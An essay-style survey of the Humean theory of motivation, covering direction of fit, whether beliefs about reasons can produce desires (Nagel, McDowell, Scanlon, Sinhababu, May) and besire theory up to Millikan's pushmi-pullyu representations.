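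This deals with several of the earlier cases. Fred has reason to change his mind about the rain even if he never does. Sue's desire gives her a reason to cheer for the 49ers while it lasts, however briefly. The would-be murderer has a subjective reason to kill, which does not imply that anything really counts in favour of killing. The man who has given up drinking is again the difficult case. If he sees nothing good about having a whisky, his craving may not give him a reason even from his own point of view. Gregory could say that the man does see something good about it, such as relief, or that a craving with no apparent point is an urge and not a desire. Either answer might be right, but the second makes the definition partly a decision about how to use the word "desire".

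A definition like Gregory's has a drawback for Humeans. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) argues that the metaphor can survive Sobel and Copp's objections if it is read normatively, but that Kantians, who think that reason can move us by itself, can happily accept that reading too. If the walker believes that she ought to drink, then from her own point of view she has a reason to drink, and nothing in Gregory's definition prevents her belief from giving her that reason.

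### Archer's comparison with assertions and commands

All of these accounts explain direction of fit by what happens, or should happen, when a state of mind and the world do not match. Archer argues in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that this is a mistake. Someone who assumes that p for the sake of argument, or fantasises that p, represents things as being a certain way, as a believer does. But she need not change anything if p is false, and a false fantasy is not even incorrect. Archer concludes that the need for revision comes from a state's *aim*, which for belief is truth, rather than from its direction of fit.

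He explains it by comparing states of mind with speech. "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" are both about the door's being shut, but they play different parts in reasoning. Suppose Professor Smith is away whenever the office door is shut. We can infer from the statement that he is away, but not from the command, which is consistent with the door's being open. Similarly, someone who believes the door is shut can infer that Smith is away, but someone who only wants it shut cannot. A state has a belief's direction of fit if it can take part in inferences in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

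Fantasies pass this test. A man pretending to be Harry Potter at a convention can infer, within the pretence, that Voldemort killed his parents. Desires do not pass it, although they may have a logic of their own. Archer thinks they are like commands in this respect. If someone orders us to fight for freedom or submit to tyranny, and then orders us not to submit, it seems to follow that we should fight. But commands are neither true nor false, so this inference can't be valid in the ordinary sense.

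This gives a neat classification, and Archer is right that the usual accounts conflate two things. But he assumes that believing something yields a state that can be true, while wanting it does not, so Sobel and Copp's complaint about truth and satisfaction applies to him too. The account is also of little use to Humeans, because it leaves open what moves people to act. A belief that one ought to drink can take part in valid inferences whether or not it moves anyone to drink.

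### Frost's demand for symmetry

Frost thinks that the whole search is hopeless, and published a version of the argument as "On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit" in 2014. Talk of two directions suggests one relation that can run either way, like a road between two towns. So an adequate theory should have this form:

- **Belief:** Ought-to-fit (mind, world)
- **Desire:** Ought-to-fit (world, mind)

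The relation must be the same in both lines, with only the order of the terms changing. This would explain why there are exactly two directions of fit, since two terms can be ordered in only two ways. The theory should also explain in what sense beliefs aim at truth and how desires or intentions are connected with intentional action. Frost argues that no account can meet all of these demands.

One difficulty is finding a single kind of "ought" that works for both beliefs and desires. A moral "ought" fails because the world morally ought not to fit a murderous desire. A biological one fails because false beliefs sometimes help an animal survive. If the "ought" comes from reasons, the two directions of fit are not mirror images, because we can have reasons *for* beliefs, whereas desires are supposed to *supply* reasons. Gregory's definition has this asymmetry. Frost thinks the best remaining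 candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one a pianist fails to meet by playing a wrong note.

Even that standard does not apply equally to beliefs and desires. Every false belief is incorrect, but when a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it (Anscombe's example), there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect. This argument is less convincing than the point about reasons, because we can say that his desire is unsatisfied without finding an object in the world that is incorrect.

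Frost's remaining difficulty is about what people can believe and desire. We can believe almost anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4. If desire-like states must be about the person's own actions, they differ from beliefs in their possible contents as well as in direction of fit. If they can be about anything, someone could have a desire-like state with the content that 2 + 2 = 4, and it becomes unclear what such states have to do with action.

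Frost also explains why it sounds odd to say that the world ought to fit our desires. Someone whose jeans from last year no longer fit may protest that they *ought* to, but this is petulant, because only a person can respond to such a demand. So if a desire creates any demand, the demand is on the person who has the desire, not on the world.

Timothy Williamson's use of the symmetry led him far from the Humean picture. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, describe how he first treated action as the mirror image of knowledge, and desire as the mirror image of belief. In 2017 he replaced desire with intention, because practical reasoning should end in an intention, not another desire. He then moved desire to the same side as belief by treating a desire for something as a belief that it is good. Miracchi and Carter reject the mirror analogy altogether, partly because they think many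 kinds of attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to demands in both directions.

Anscombe probably did not mean to propose any such symmetry. Her example is about a list that expresses an intention or an order, and it does not mention desires. Frost reads her as comparing a state of mind with an event. The detective has a mistaken belief, while the shopper makes a mistake in what he does. Someone can make the second kind of mistake without the first, for example by saying "Now I press Button A" and clumsily pressing Button B.

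Sergio Tenenbaum also doubts that the example is about belief and desire. He thinks the shopper and the detective make different mistakes in inference. The shopper goes wrong in moving from something general (butter) to a particular packet, and the detective in moving from a particular packet to a general description. Tenenbaum finds a real contrast between theoretical reasoning, which evidence should guide, and practical reasoning, which an idea of the good should guide. But he sees no way to state the contrast without circularity, and he doubts that it can serve the philosophical purposes people have wanted direction of fit to serve.

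A Humean can accept much of this. In a footnote that Frost discusses, Smith says he would rather talk directly about patterns of dispositions than about directions of fit. His argument depends on belief and desire excluding each other, not on their being mirror images. Symmetry would not have guaranteed exclusion anyway, since a relation can run in both directions at once, as when two neighbours owe each other money.

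### Whether a definition would help the Humean

Mary Coleman argued in 2008 that the basic weakness of Smith's defence is that no single notion of direction of fit supports every stage of it. The definitions above support her claim. Smith can use the everyday idea that the shopper should change his basket, not his list, to make it plausible that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit. To conclude that this state is a desire, he needs "must fit" to mean that the person is disposed to bring something about. To show that the state is not a belief, he needs the two directions of fit to exclude each other. But we can infer little about dispositions from the everyday idea, and a state that disposes someone to bring something about could still be a belief. Smith bases the exclusion on how states respond to contrary perceptions, the part of his account that Sobel and Copp's examples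 damage most.

Law goes further and argues that direction of fit is irrelevant to the dispute. Humeans reason that beliefs have one direction of fit, motivating states have the other, and no state can have both, so no belief can be a motivating state. Law grants that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards but sees no reason why a single state could not be subject to both. Suppose someone will give you a fortune if you believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you somehow manage to believe it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it, but these don't contradict each other because they are different sorts of reason.

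The example does not show quite as much as Law wants, because it does not describe a belief with a desire's direction of fit. The money gives you a reason to *keep* a state of mind, whereas a desire is supposed to give you a reason to change the world, and your belief about the pixies does not make you want there to be any. But Law has shown that we can't infer that two standards exclude each other merely from their different directions, and Humeans who use a normative definition have usually needed that inference.

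### What remains without the metaphor

These critics can all accept that belief and desire are different. Sobel and Copp think functionalism might still be true. On this view, a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a person's mental life. A functionalist could distinguish the two by many differences at once, including the inferences that each takes part in. *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) likewise recommends dropping the metaphor because the roles of belief and desire are more complicated than it suggests. A functionalist could also accept some of the circularity in Smith's test by defining belief, desire and perception together, through their joint effect on what people do. This kind of circularity can be harmless, since we also can't explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers.

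A Humean can therefore keep most of Smith's account of desire. The vain man's dispositions to seek out mirrors can still count as a desire to look at himself. The Humean can also keep the claim that anyone who acts for a reason is in some state that plays this role.

The Humean can't keep the quick argument that a belief could never play the motivating role. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* takes "direction of fit" to distinguish two roles, responding to evidence and having the power to motivate, and points out that one state might have both. The walker's belief could respond to evidence about whether she has reason to drink and also move her to drink. We might then call it a belief or a desire, depending on which role we had in mind.

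To rule this out, the Humean has to show that the two roles belong to separate states in actual people. Smith's depressed person, whose belief outlasts her motivation, is some evidence for this. But an anti-Humean can reply that she had only one state, which has lost one of its roles and kept the other, as a penknife with a broken blade may still open bottles.

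## Desires produced by beliefs about reasons

The walker's belief may have produced her desire even if, as Smith thinks, the two are separate states. Her action would then have started from a belief, although it also involved a desire. Anti-Humeans who take this view reject the third Humean thesis, that reasoning cannot produce a new desire from beliefs alone.

### Shopping for tomorrow

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires from motivated ones. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, come over us. Lack of food causes hunger, but it is not a hungry person's reason for being hungry. We arrive at motivated desires by deliberating, and can give reasons for them as we can for actions. A hungry woman who finds her fridge empty wants to go to the shop, and her reason for wanting to go is the same as her reason for going. Everyone agrees that some desires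 are motivated, but Nagel asks whether every motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one.

Philippa Foot, who took up Nagel's argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Suppose he has just eaten a large lunch, so he is not hungry now. A Humean will say that he already wants not to be hungry tomorrow, and that this desire motivates him to go. Nagel agrees that the man has the desire, but thinks we can say so only because his reason for shopping is that he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows.

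1. The man shops because he believes that shopping will prevent him from being hungry tomorrow.
2. It follows that he wants not to be hungry tomorrow.
3. Since the second claim follows from the first, it means no more than the first, and the desire is not a further cause of his shopping.

In Nagel's words, the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of the belief's moving him.

On this view, he is moved by recognising that he will have a reason to eat tomorrow, which gives him a reason to prepare now. He can recognise this because he thinks of the present as one time among others in his life, and of tomorrow as no less real. Nagel also points out that if our reasons depended on our present desires, someone who will badly want to speak Italian next month, but has no desire about it now, would have no reason to buy a phrasebook. She could even have a reason to prepare for something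 she knows she won't want when the time comes. Nagel thinks such imprudence is irrational. He argues for altruism in a similar way. An altruist thinks of himself as one person among others, so another person's need can move him even if he had no earlier desire to help.

Pigden thinks that this short passage has bewitched a generation of philosophers. The step from the second claim to the third is weak. If someone has sunburn, it follows that the sun burned her, but the sun still caused the burn. Similarly, "he is shopping to avoid being hungry" may imply that the man has a desire because explanations of this kind report what a desire has caused. Nagel has shown that we can't infer that every action *starts* from a desire just because every action *involves* one. This result is useful because Humeans are tempted to make that inference, but it does not show that the man would have gone shopping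 if he had not already cared about tomorrow.

The irrationality of imprudence doesn't show this either. A Humean can agree that it is irrational to be indifferent to tomorrow's hunger, and add that an indifferent man will stay at home. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, a motivated desire could be among the causes of an action only if it were a mental event and came after either an unmotivated desire or a judgement that can itself motivate. Nagel believes that judgements about reasons can motivate, but that is what the Humean denies.

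### Desires ascribed afterwards

John McDowell applied this argument to morality in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), a reply to Foot, who then thought moral requirements give reasons only to people with suitable desires. If we say that a man did something because he saw that it would serve his interests, we may already have shown what he found attractive about it. We also credit him with a desire for his own future happiness, but McDowell says this is "simply consequential on" our taking him to act for that reason.

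McDowell thinks the same is true of virtuous people. The woman on the train sees that an old man needs her seat, which is enough to explain why she stands. We can add that she wanted to help him, but her view of the situation didn't need a separate desire to move her to act. McDowell concludes that nobody could fully share her view and see no reason to stand, so the passenger who stays in his seat must be missing something.

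McDowell's claim is plausible in some cases, because people who ignore others often haven't taken in what those others are going through. But it seems possible to understand someone's situation perfectly and not care. If the only sign that the passenger has missed something is that he does not stand up, McDowell's claim is as hard to test as a Humean's appeal to unconscious desires. Pigden finds no argument in the paper, apart from Nagel's, that beliefs can motivate without independent desires.

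Nagel and McDowell still allow that some desires, such as thirst, are independent causes of action. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this a "hybrid" theory. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he defends a "pure" theory, on which desires are never independent causes. Two beliefs alone motivate the person, one about how things are and one about how they would be if the person acted. The walker believes that her bottle is empty and that it would be full if she climbed down to the stream. These beliefs together move her, and her desire to fill the bottle is just her being moved by them.

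A companion might share both beliefs and stay on the path. Dancy accepts this because he thinks the same beliefs can move one person and not another, even when the second person lacks no desire that the first has. This avoids an obvious counterexample but doesn't explain why only one of the walkers is moved. Thirst is also a particularly bad case for the pure theory, since the walker's thirst will get worse whatever she believes about the stream. According to Pigden, Dancy admits that he never offers an explicit argument for the theory and relies on Nagel's passage to get it started. Darwall (2003) reports in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* that Dancy holds in a later book, *Practical Reality*, that neither the state of desiring something nor the fact that one desires it is ever a motivating reason.

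### Desire as directed attention

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a different account of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A person desires something in his "directed-attention" sense if her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. A thirsty person keeps thinking how pleasant a drink would be, and takes this pleasure as a reason to drink. Scanlon thinks that seeing this reason is what moves her, so desires can motivate only because they contain something like a belief.

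It can seem to a person that she has a reason even when she judges that she doesn't. An ex-smoker may feel drawn to a cigarette while believing that she has no reason to smoke it. People also do things they have no desire to do in this sense, such as when they have to give a friend bad news.

Scanlon relies heavily on the example of a man who turns on every radio he finds. The man sees nothing good about the radios' being on, and Scanlon concludes that he has a mere urge and that ordinary desire must involve seeing something as a reason. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, think the man may also lack the dispositions that usually come with wanting something, such as making plans to get it, thinking about it and objecting when others get in the way. If his arm simply shoots out whenever he passes a radio, he may have none of these. Even if he also kept thinking how nice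 it would be if every radio were on, he might deny that he wants to turn them on and ask a doctor to help him get rid of the thought, in which case he would have two obsessions but no desire.

If this is right, Scanlon's condition is not sufficient for desire. It does not seem to be necessary either, since a baby can want its mother to pick it up, and a cat can want its dinner, without having any concept of a reason. These are good objections to directed attention as a general account of desire, but they are less of a problem for Scanlon's claim that a rational adult who judges that she has a compelling reason to do something needs no further desire in order to do it.

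Copp and Sobel reply by asking what makes her rational. On Scanlon's own account, a rational person is disposed to do what she judges she has reason to do, so this disposition is part of the full explanation of her action. A Humean could call it a desire to do what she has reason to do. If that sounds wrong, he could call it a "desire-like" state, which Copp and Sobel regard as a trivial change to the theory.

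They agree with Scanlon that we would not normally mention this state when explaining ourselves. But suppose a father breaks off a conversation with his wife and runs out of the room to stop their child from falling down the stairs. He would not mention his love for the child when explaining why he ran, although he ran partly out of love.

### Desires at work in the background

In *Backgrounding Desire* (1990), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith distinguish between desires in the background and the foreground of a decision. A desire is in the background if it helps to produce the decision. It is also in the foreground if the person thinks about the desire and treats having it as a reason. The father's love is only in the background, because he is thinking about the child and the stairs. When a smoker thinks "I won't get any work done until I satisfy this craving", her craving is also in the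 foreground.

Pettit and Smith think that desires are always in the background when people act for reasons, but often not in the foreground. A Humean should therefore expect the woman on the train to report that she thought only of the old man's need. When Scanlon examines his own experience, the only source of motivation he can see is taking something as a reason. That is weak evidence against a background desire, because he could have one without thinking about it.

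But the distinction does not settle when the desire began, because a desire that the woman's belief produced a moment before she stood would also have been in the background. Humeans who want to show that reason cannot create desires need to explain where the background desires come from.

### A Humean account of where desires come from

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, combines two propositions.

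- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action:** action requires a desire, and it requires no other mental state except a belief about means.
- **Desire Out? Desire In!:** his version of the third Humean thesis, on which reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises.

The latter proposition restricts only reasoning, so it allows illness, habit or a blow on the head to give someone a new desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, points out that Smith breaks this rule when he lets a belief about what one would want if fully rational produce a desire, because that belief is about a desire but is not itself a desire.

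Ralph Wedgwood considered a version of the Humean theory on which motivation must ultimately come from desires that rationality does not require. Sinhababu leaves this condition out. If rationality required a desire for pleasure, the condition would prevent this desire from being the source of anyone's motivation, which would be strange. He also claims only that his two propositions are true of human beings, not of every possible agent, so psychological evidence could refute them.

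Sinhababu describes several effects of desire besides action, to make the theory more than a definition. When we want something, we feel pleasure if it starts to seem more likely or if we imagine it vividly, and displeasure if it starts to seem less likely. Our attention tends to go to things we associate with it. Vivid images also strengthen a desire for a while, and strengthen the feelings that go with it even more. Hume illustrated this with the Athenian leader Themistocles' secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. The Athenians knew only that the plan was very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted against it. Hume thought they might have voted differently if they had been able to imagine ruling the sea.

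The American philosopher Stephen Darwall described an apparent counterexample to the Humean theory in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up in a comfortable small town and is only vaguely aware of suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages, and whose employers have used violence to stop them from forming a union. She is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall argues that she need not have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering. Her new awareness of the workers' suffering can explain why she now wants to help.

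Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock and dismay are evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer. Someone with this desire will feel displeasure on learning there is more suffering than she thought, and the vivid scenes in the film will increase it. Darwall objects that such a desire would have led her to think about suffering and look for ways to relieve it. Sinhababu replies that he strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but most days he does not think about it because he believes she is safe. A bad dream would be enough to bring his desire to mind, whereas nothing in Roberta's sheltered life had brought hers to mind.

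Darwall also doubts that she saw the workers' plight as an "opportunity" to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees, but says a Humean need not describe her this way. She would presumably be content if someone else helped the workers. She instead has an aversion to suffering, and an aversion produces dismay when its object turns out to be real.

Sinhababu then imagines a slightly sadistic man named Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton sees the same film, pictures the workers' situation just as vividly, and looks for a summer job helping management fight the union. This is a good argument against the view that a vivid grasp of the facts is enough to motivate anyone. It is weaker against the view that Roberta acted on a belief about what she *ought* to do, since Pinkerton may not have that belief.

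An anti-Humean could say that the belief that the workers were being wronged caused both Roberta's dismay and her desire to help. Sinhababu admits that, for her case alone, this explanation looks as good as the Humean one. But he argues that the Humean theory explains human action as a whole more simply. Both sides need desires to explain what people do when they are hungry, thirsty or lustful. Only anti-Humeans also need a kind of reasoning that turns beliefs into new desires, and there is no equally uncontroversial example of it.

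Sinhababu explains the feeling of duty in the same way. A teacher who has promised to return papers tomorrow misses a party to stay in and grade them. He may say he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu suggests that the teacher wants to go to the party but has a stronger aversion to breaking his promise. This would explain why he is disappointed to miss the party but anxious at the thought of facing his students without their papers. Anti-Humeans also have to accept that aversions exist, because someone moving away from a swarm of bees feels anxious too, and not out of duty. The person with bad news for a friend may likewise have two aversions, one to upsetting the friend and a stronger one to leaving him in ignorance.

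These explanations are better than inventing a desire for each action, because they also predict how people will feel. The predictions are less clear when people do their duty calmly. Sinhababu says that reliable people don't vividly imagine failing, so their aversion to it stays calm. If someone offered his family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-storey window, he would refuse out of a strong desire to live, without picturing the fall. This is plausible, but it means that neither anxiety nor calm counts against the theory unless we know what the person was imagining.

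### Acting because one believes it is right

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, changes the example. In his version, Roberta comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and helps because of this belief. It is no longer enough to say that she already disliked suffering, because that does not explain how her belief about *obligation* moved her. A Humean will probably have to say that she wanted to do whatever was right. The two explanations are then:

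- **Anti-Humean:** Roberta believes that helping is right. This makes her want to help for its own sake, and she helps.
- **Humean:** Roberta already wants to do whatever is right, and she believes that helping is right. She therefore wants to help as a way of doing what is right, and she helps.

May argues that the anti-Humean explanation is closer to how we ordinarily explain actions. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison, he said he had decided to do it simply because he thought it was right. May also searched the web and found over 35 million results for phrases such as "because it was the right thing to do" and "because she thought it was the right thing to do", but only 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". Humeans can say that the more common explanations leave a desire unstated, but May thinks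 they need to give a reason to believe this.

Humeans can reply using Pettit and Smith's distinction. People leave out what they take for granted, as when the father doesn't mention that he loves his child. About half of May's 35 million results mention neither a belief nor a desire, only that the action was right. Nobody would conclude that those people acted without believing it was right, so the results are weak evidence that they acted without an earlier desire.

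May's replies to the Humeans' own arguments are more convincing. He points out that his account needs only ordinary beliefs and desires, not a new kind of mental state. It does add another way of getting from a belief to a desire, but Humeans already accept that a belief can lead to a desire when the person has a suitable earlier desire. May also doubts that simplicity is a good guide to the mind. Psychologists who study memory, for example, have come to distinguish several kinds of memory with different functions.

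James Lenman, a Humean, allows that a belief could cause a desire by itself but denies that it could make the desire rationally intelligible. He compares such a desire to wanting to put parsley on the moon because there is none there. May replies that the cases differ because a person's belief that an action is right shows what they saw in it. Lenman could answer that we find this intelligible only because we assume that people want to do what is right, but he would then be assuming the Humean theory without arguing for it.

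Some people who believe that an action is right come to want to do it, while others don't. May thinks the difference is a disposition to form desires that match one's moral beliefs. He denies that this disposition is itself a desire, because it does not represent a goal. He compares it to the disposition to infer "the library is closed" from "it is Sunday" and "if it is Sunday, the library is closed". People can make this inference without believing that inferences of this form are valid. If they always needed such a belief, they would need another belief to apply it, and so on forever.

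This is much the same disposition that Copp and Sobel would let a Humean call "desire-like". If a desire is any state that helps beliefs produce action, the disagreement about this disposition is mostly verbal. But on Sinhababu's account, a desire to do what is right should also affect what a person notices and what pleases or upsets her. A bare disposition to form desires need not do either, so which of the two people have is a factual question.

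### Telling a new desire from an old one

Suppose we could study Roberta before and after she became convinced that she ought to help the workers. If we had shown her pictures of another disaster beforehand, and they had upset her and made her want to help, she probably already had a general aversion to suffering. The new information would then have given an old desire a new object. If the pictures had not moved her, and she began to care only after an argument persuaded her that she had an obligation, the belief would more likely have produced a new desire. A dry argument would be a better test than a film, since a film can change her beliefs and intensify an existing desire at the same time.

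An earlier desire to do whatever is right is harder to rule out, because it could have stayed latent, like Sinhababu's desire for his mother's safety. But moral questions should be enough to activate it. If Roberta had this desire, we would expect her to be anxious when she was unsure whether she was doing wrong, relieved to find that she wasn't, and inclined to find out what was right before she had reached any view about the workers. If she had only May's disposition, her moral beliefs would produce desires, but there would be no reason to expect the earlier anxiety or curiosity. A Humean would have trouble explaining someone who never showed any interest in doing right as such, but who reliably came to want whatever she concluded was right.

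We could also try to persuade her that she had no obligation to help, without changing her view of how much the workers were suffering. If she had been helping them only as a way of doing what was right, she should lose her desire to help. If she still wanted to help, she might have an old aversion to suffering, or her belief that she was obligated might have produced a desire that no longer depended on that belief. The earlier pictures would help us decide between these explanations. If she no longer wanted to help, we would learn as little as we did from the walker whose doctor withdrew the warning, since Humeans and anti-Humeans both expect this. Loss of motivation after a brain injury is similarly ambiguous, because the injury could have removed either an old desire or the disposition to form new ones.

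## States that are belief and desire at once

May and Sinhababu disagree about where Roberta's desire to help came from, but both think she has a desire as well as a belief by the time she acts. Some anti-Humeans think a single state can be both a belief and a desire. *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (Edwards 2011) traces the word "besire" for such a state to a 1986 paper by J. E. J. Altham. If the woman on the train has a besire, the same state represents giving up her seat as right and moves her to give it up.

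Zangwill, who rejects besires, points out that a besire must be more than a belief and a desire that occur together. If each could occur without the other, a Humean could agree with everything the besire theorist said and count two states instead of one.

### Smith's charge of incoherence

Smith objects that a single perception would have to both remove a besire and leave it in place. If the woman's state were both a belief that she is standing and a desire to be standing, noticing that she was still in her seat would have to remove the state because it is a belief and leave it in place because it is a desire.

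The usual reply, which Huw Price gave in 1989, is that the two directions of fit belong to different contents, as with the walker's belief that she ought to drink and her goal of drinking. Little (1997), in *Virtue as knowledge*, describes a besire as a believing attitude towards one proposition and a desiring attitude towards another. The woman believes that *it is right to give up her seat*, and the same state moves her to *give it up*, so the state can persist when she notices that she is still sitting. If she instead learns that the man has a bad back and finds sitting painful, she has evidence that giving him the seat isn't right. The state should then disappear, and her motivation with it, so neither perception requires the state both to persist and to disappear.

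This is also a more natural account of moral belief. As Bromwich points out, someone who believes that adultery is wrong tends to be faithful and to disapprove of affairs, not to try to *make* adultery wrong. Holton says the same of the belief that racism is wrong, which might come with a desire for less racism. Smith's charge therefore refutes a kind of besire that defenders of moral besires don't need.

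Edwards offers another, less successful reply. He thinks that one thing can have two opposite tendencies at once, because the attacking players in an American football team try to score and, by keeping the ball, also stop the other side from scoring. But scoring and keeping the ball from the opponents are compatible, whereas Smith's problem was about a state that would have to both vanish and persist in response to the same event.

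Holton thinks Smith still has an argument from simplicity. If ordinary beliefs and desires explain everything that besires explain, we have no reason to believe in besires. Besire theorists might say that only a besire explains why a virtuous person so reliably does what she thinks is right. Smith replies that part of being virtuous is having certain desires, and these explain her reliability. This is a fair reply, though it is unclear which side has the simpler theory. The Humean has fewer *kinds* of state but needs at least two states to explain what the woman on the train did, while the besire theorist needs only one.

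### Can the two halves come apart?

Smith's other objection is that people can keep a moral belief but lose the motivation that went with it, as seems to happen in depression and weakness of will. A besire theorist has to say that the two cannot exist separately, "not even modally", as Smith puts it. The reply that they have different contents makes this objection more pressing, because if the belief is about what is right and the drive is towards doing something, it is easy to imagine a person who has only one of them.

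The view in Little's title, that virtue is a kind of knowledge, suggests how McDowell would explain the unmoved passenger. On this account, the woman who stopped caring after twenty years of work with the sick and poor no longer has the same belief, only a poorer one. This may be true if, for example, she no longer notices when her patients are in pain. But she might still be able to explain to a new volunteer exactly why the work matters.

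A besire theorist could make the weaker claim that the belief that helping is right may be a besire in some people and an ordinary belief in others. The ordinary cases would not show that a besire is two states, just as the existence of sofas that are not beds and beds that are not sofas does not show that a sofa bed is two pieces of furniture. Moral judgement would then no longer guarantee motivation, which Edwards accepts. He argues that a besire could have the capacity to motivate without always motivating, so someone could believe in besires and still be an externalist.

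Clean cases in which someone has one half without the other are also hard to find. *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) suggests that believing something would be good is probably not quite the same as wanting it, but that only "an unusual psychological wedge" could separate them. The woman who has given up her work may still feel a pang when she walks past the clinic. If such traces always remain, Smith's examples prove less than he thinks. But the traces wouldn't prove that there is only one state, since two states that constantly reinforce each other would also be hard to separate.

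Simon Blackburn objects to besires on moral grounds. In his example, boys at a boarding school tease a newcomer. He thinks we can criticise them only if we distinguish what they notice about the newcomer from their attitude to it. If noticing and reacting were a single besire, we could say only that the boys lacked the right one. But a besire theorist need not treat every observation as part of a besire. The boys may know that the newcomer is miserable, which is an ordinary belief, yet fail to judge that teasing him is cruel, and we can criticise them for that failure.

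### Bromwich on knives and forks

Besire theorists usually treat moral beliefs as exceptional, and so have to explain why these beliefs can motivate people when other beliefs can't. Bromwich avoids this problem by arguing that *every* belief can motivate. In her example, David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, and Carole asks him whether they are. If he hears and understands her, and has no wish to deceive or ignore her, he will say yes. Bromwich's "minimal thesis" is that someone believes that p only if, other things being equal, she would say yes when asked whether p. Bromwich thinks David's belief is enough to explain his answer.

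A Humean will say that David also wanted to be honest or helpful. Bromwich considers this a tie so far, and gives two reasons to favour her side. One is that if David did not answer, most people would look for a positive reason for his silence, such as a grudge, while a Humean could say that he simply had no desire to answer. The Humean might reply that people always have a background desire to cooperate in conversation, which would explain why silence is surprising. Bromwich thinks this desire is too sophisticated for a three-year-old, who will still say yes if asked whether he has jam on his hands. But the Humean can attribute a simpler desire to the child, since small children like attention from adults.

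Her other reason comes from an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. They had people do tedious tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks more favourably than those paid $20. On Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to act against what they believe. Those paid $20 had a good enough excuse for doing so, but those paid $1 relieved the discomfort by changing their minds. Bromwich infers that if David acted as if the cutlery were not on the table, for no particular reason, he would probably stop believing that it was. She uses this to answer the objection that a belief could survive without its power to motivate.

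The experiment supports Bromwich less than she suggests. It shows behaviour changing a belief, whereas she needs a belief to produce behaviour without help from a desire. Festinger also compared the urge to reduce dissonance to hunger and thirst, which makes it sound like an ordinary desire. Bromwich replies that theories that explain dissonance by a desire, such as the desire for a consistent self-image, have done badly in later experiments. But a Humean needs only a simpler desire, such as an aversion to the unpleasant feeling of dissonance.

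Even if David's belief is enough to make him say yes, saying yes is still far from acting morally. Bromwich holds that a desire disposes someone to bring about what she desires, while a belief disposes her to act *as if* it were true. If Mary believes there is a fire in the kitchen, she might call the fire brigade, smother the flames or scream. Bromwich accepts that further beliefs or desires are needed to determine which of these she does. An arsonist with the same belief might watch it burn. And if the woman on the train believes she ought to stand, she can act as if this were true by staying seated and saying "yes, I ought to".

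### Two directions of fit towards one content

A besire avoids Smith's charge if its two directions of fit have different contents, so it matters whether the contents must differ. Laitinen argues in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that nothing could have both directions of fit towards the *same* content. Suppose a list includes bananas and there are none in the basket. If the list were both a shopping list and a detective's record, someone should add bananas to the basket and also cross them off the list. But then there would be bananas in the basket and none on the list, so both would have to change again, and so on forever. If we define direction of fit by tendencies instead of by what should happen, the two tendencies cancel each other out.

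Laitinen's main target is the American philosopher John Searle, who thinks people create institutions by making declarations with both directions of fit. A group that declares squirrel pelts to be money represents them as money and thereby makes them money. The content is the same in both directions, so, as Laitinen observes, the reply that works for moral besires doesn't work here. He thinks Searle has confused having a direction of fit with bringing something about. A stone, for example, can break a window without having any direction of fit.

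This argument assumes that a state with both directions of fit would require both the list and the basket to change. But such a state might require only that one or the other change until they match. Laitinen could object that the detective could then correct his record by putting bananas in the basket, which a detective should not do. This is a good objection for records and beliefs, but intentions seem more flexible.

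Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that intentions have both directions of fit. She named such representations after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. A woman who intends to catch the eight o'clock train relies on this intention both to get her to the station and to plan her day around being on the train. Millikan thinks it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same information twice, once as a goal and once as a prediction. The woman hurries if she sees that she is running late, and gives up the intention if she hears that the train is cancelled. She has no reason to do both, so the endless alternation between list and basket does not arise.

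A defender of Laitinen could say that the agent has an intention with one direction of fit and a separate expectation based on it. Millikan's point about waste is a reason to expect a single state, but evolution has produced plenty of duplication. Only evidence about how the brain stores plans could settle whether there is one state or two.

Millikan's other examples are simpler. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call's function is to get the chicks to come, but coming does them good only if there is food there, so Millikan thinks the call both directs them to come and describes where food is. She assumes that the call leads directly to running, without the chicks first forming a belief that there is food and combining it with a desire to eat to work out what to do. A honeybee's dance similarly shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there.

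Millikan regards these representations as more primitive than beliefs or desires. Keeping information about the world separate from goals benefits only an animal that can combine the two, which takes some practical reasoning. If she is right, besires are less strange than they seem, because separate beliefs and desires evolved later from states that both represented the world and directed action.

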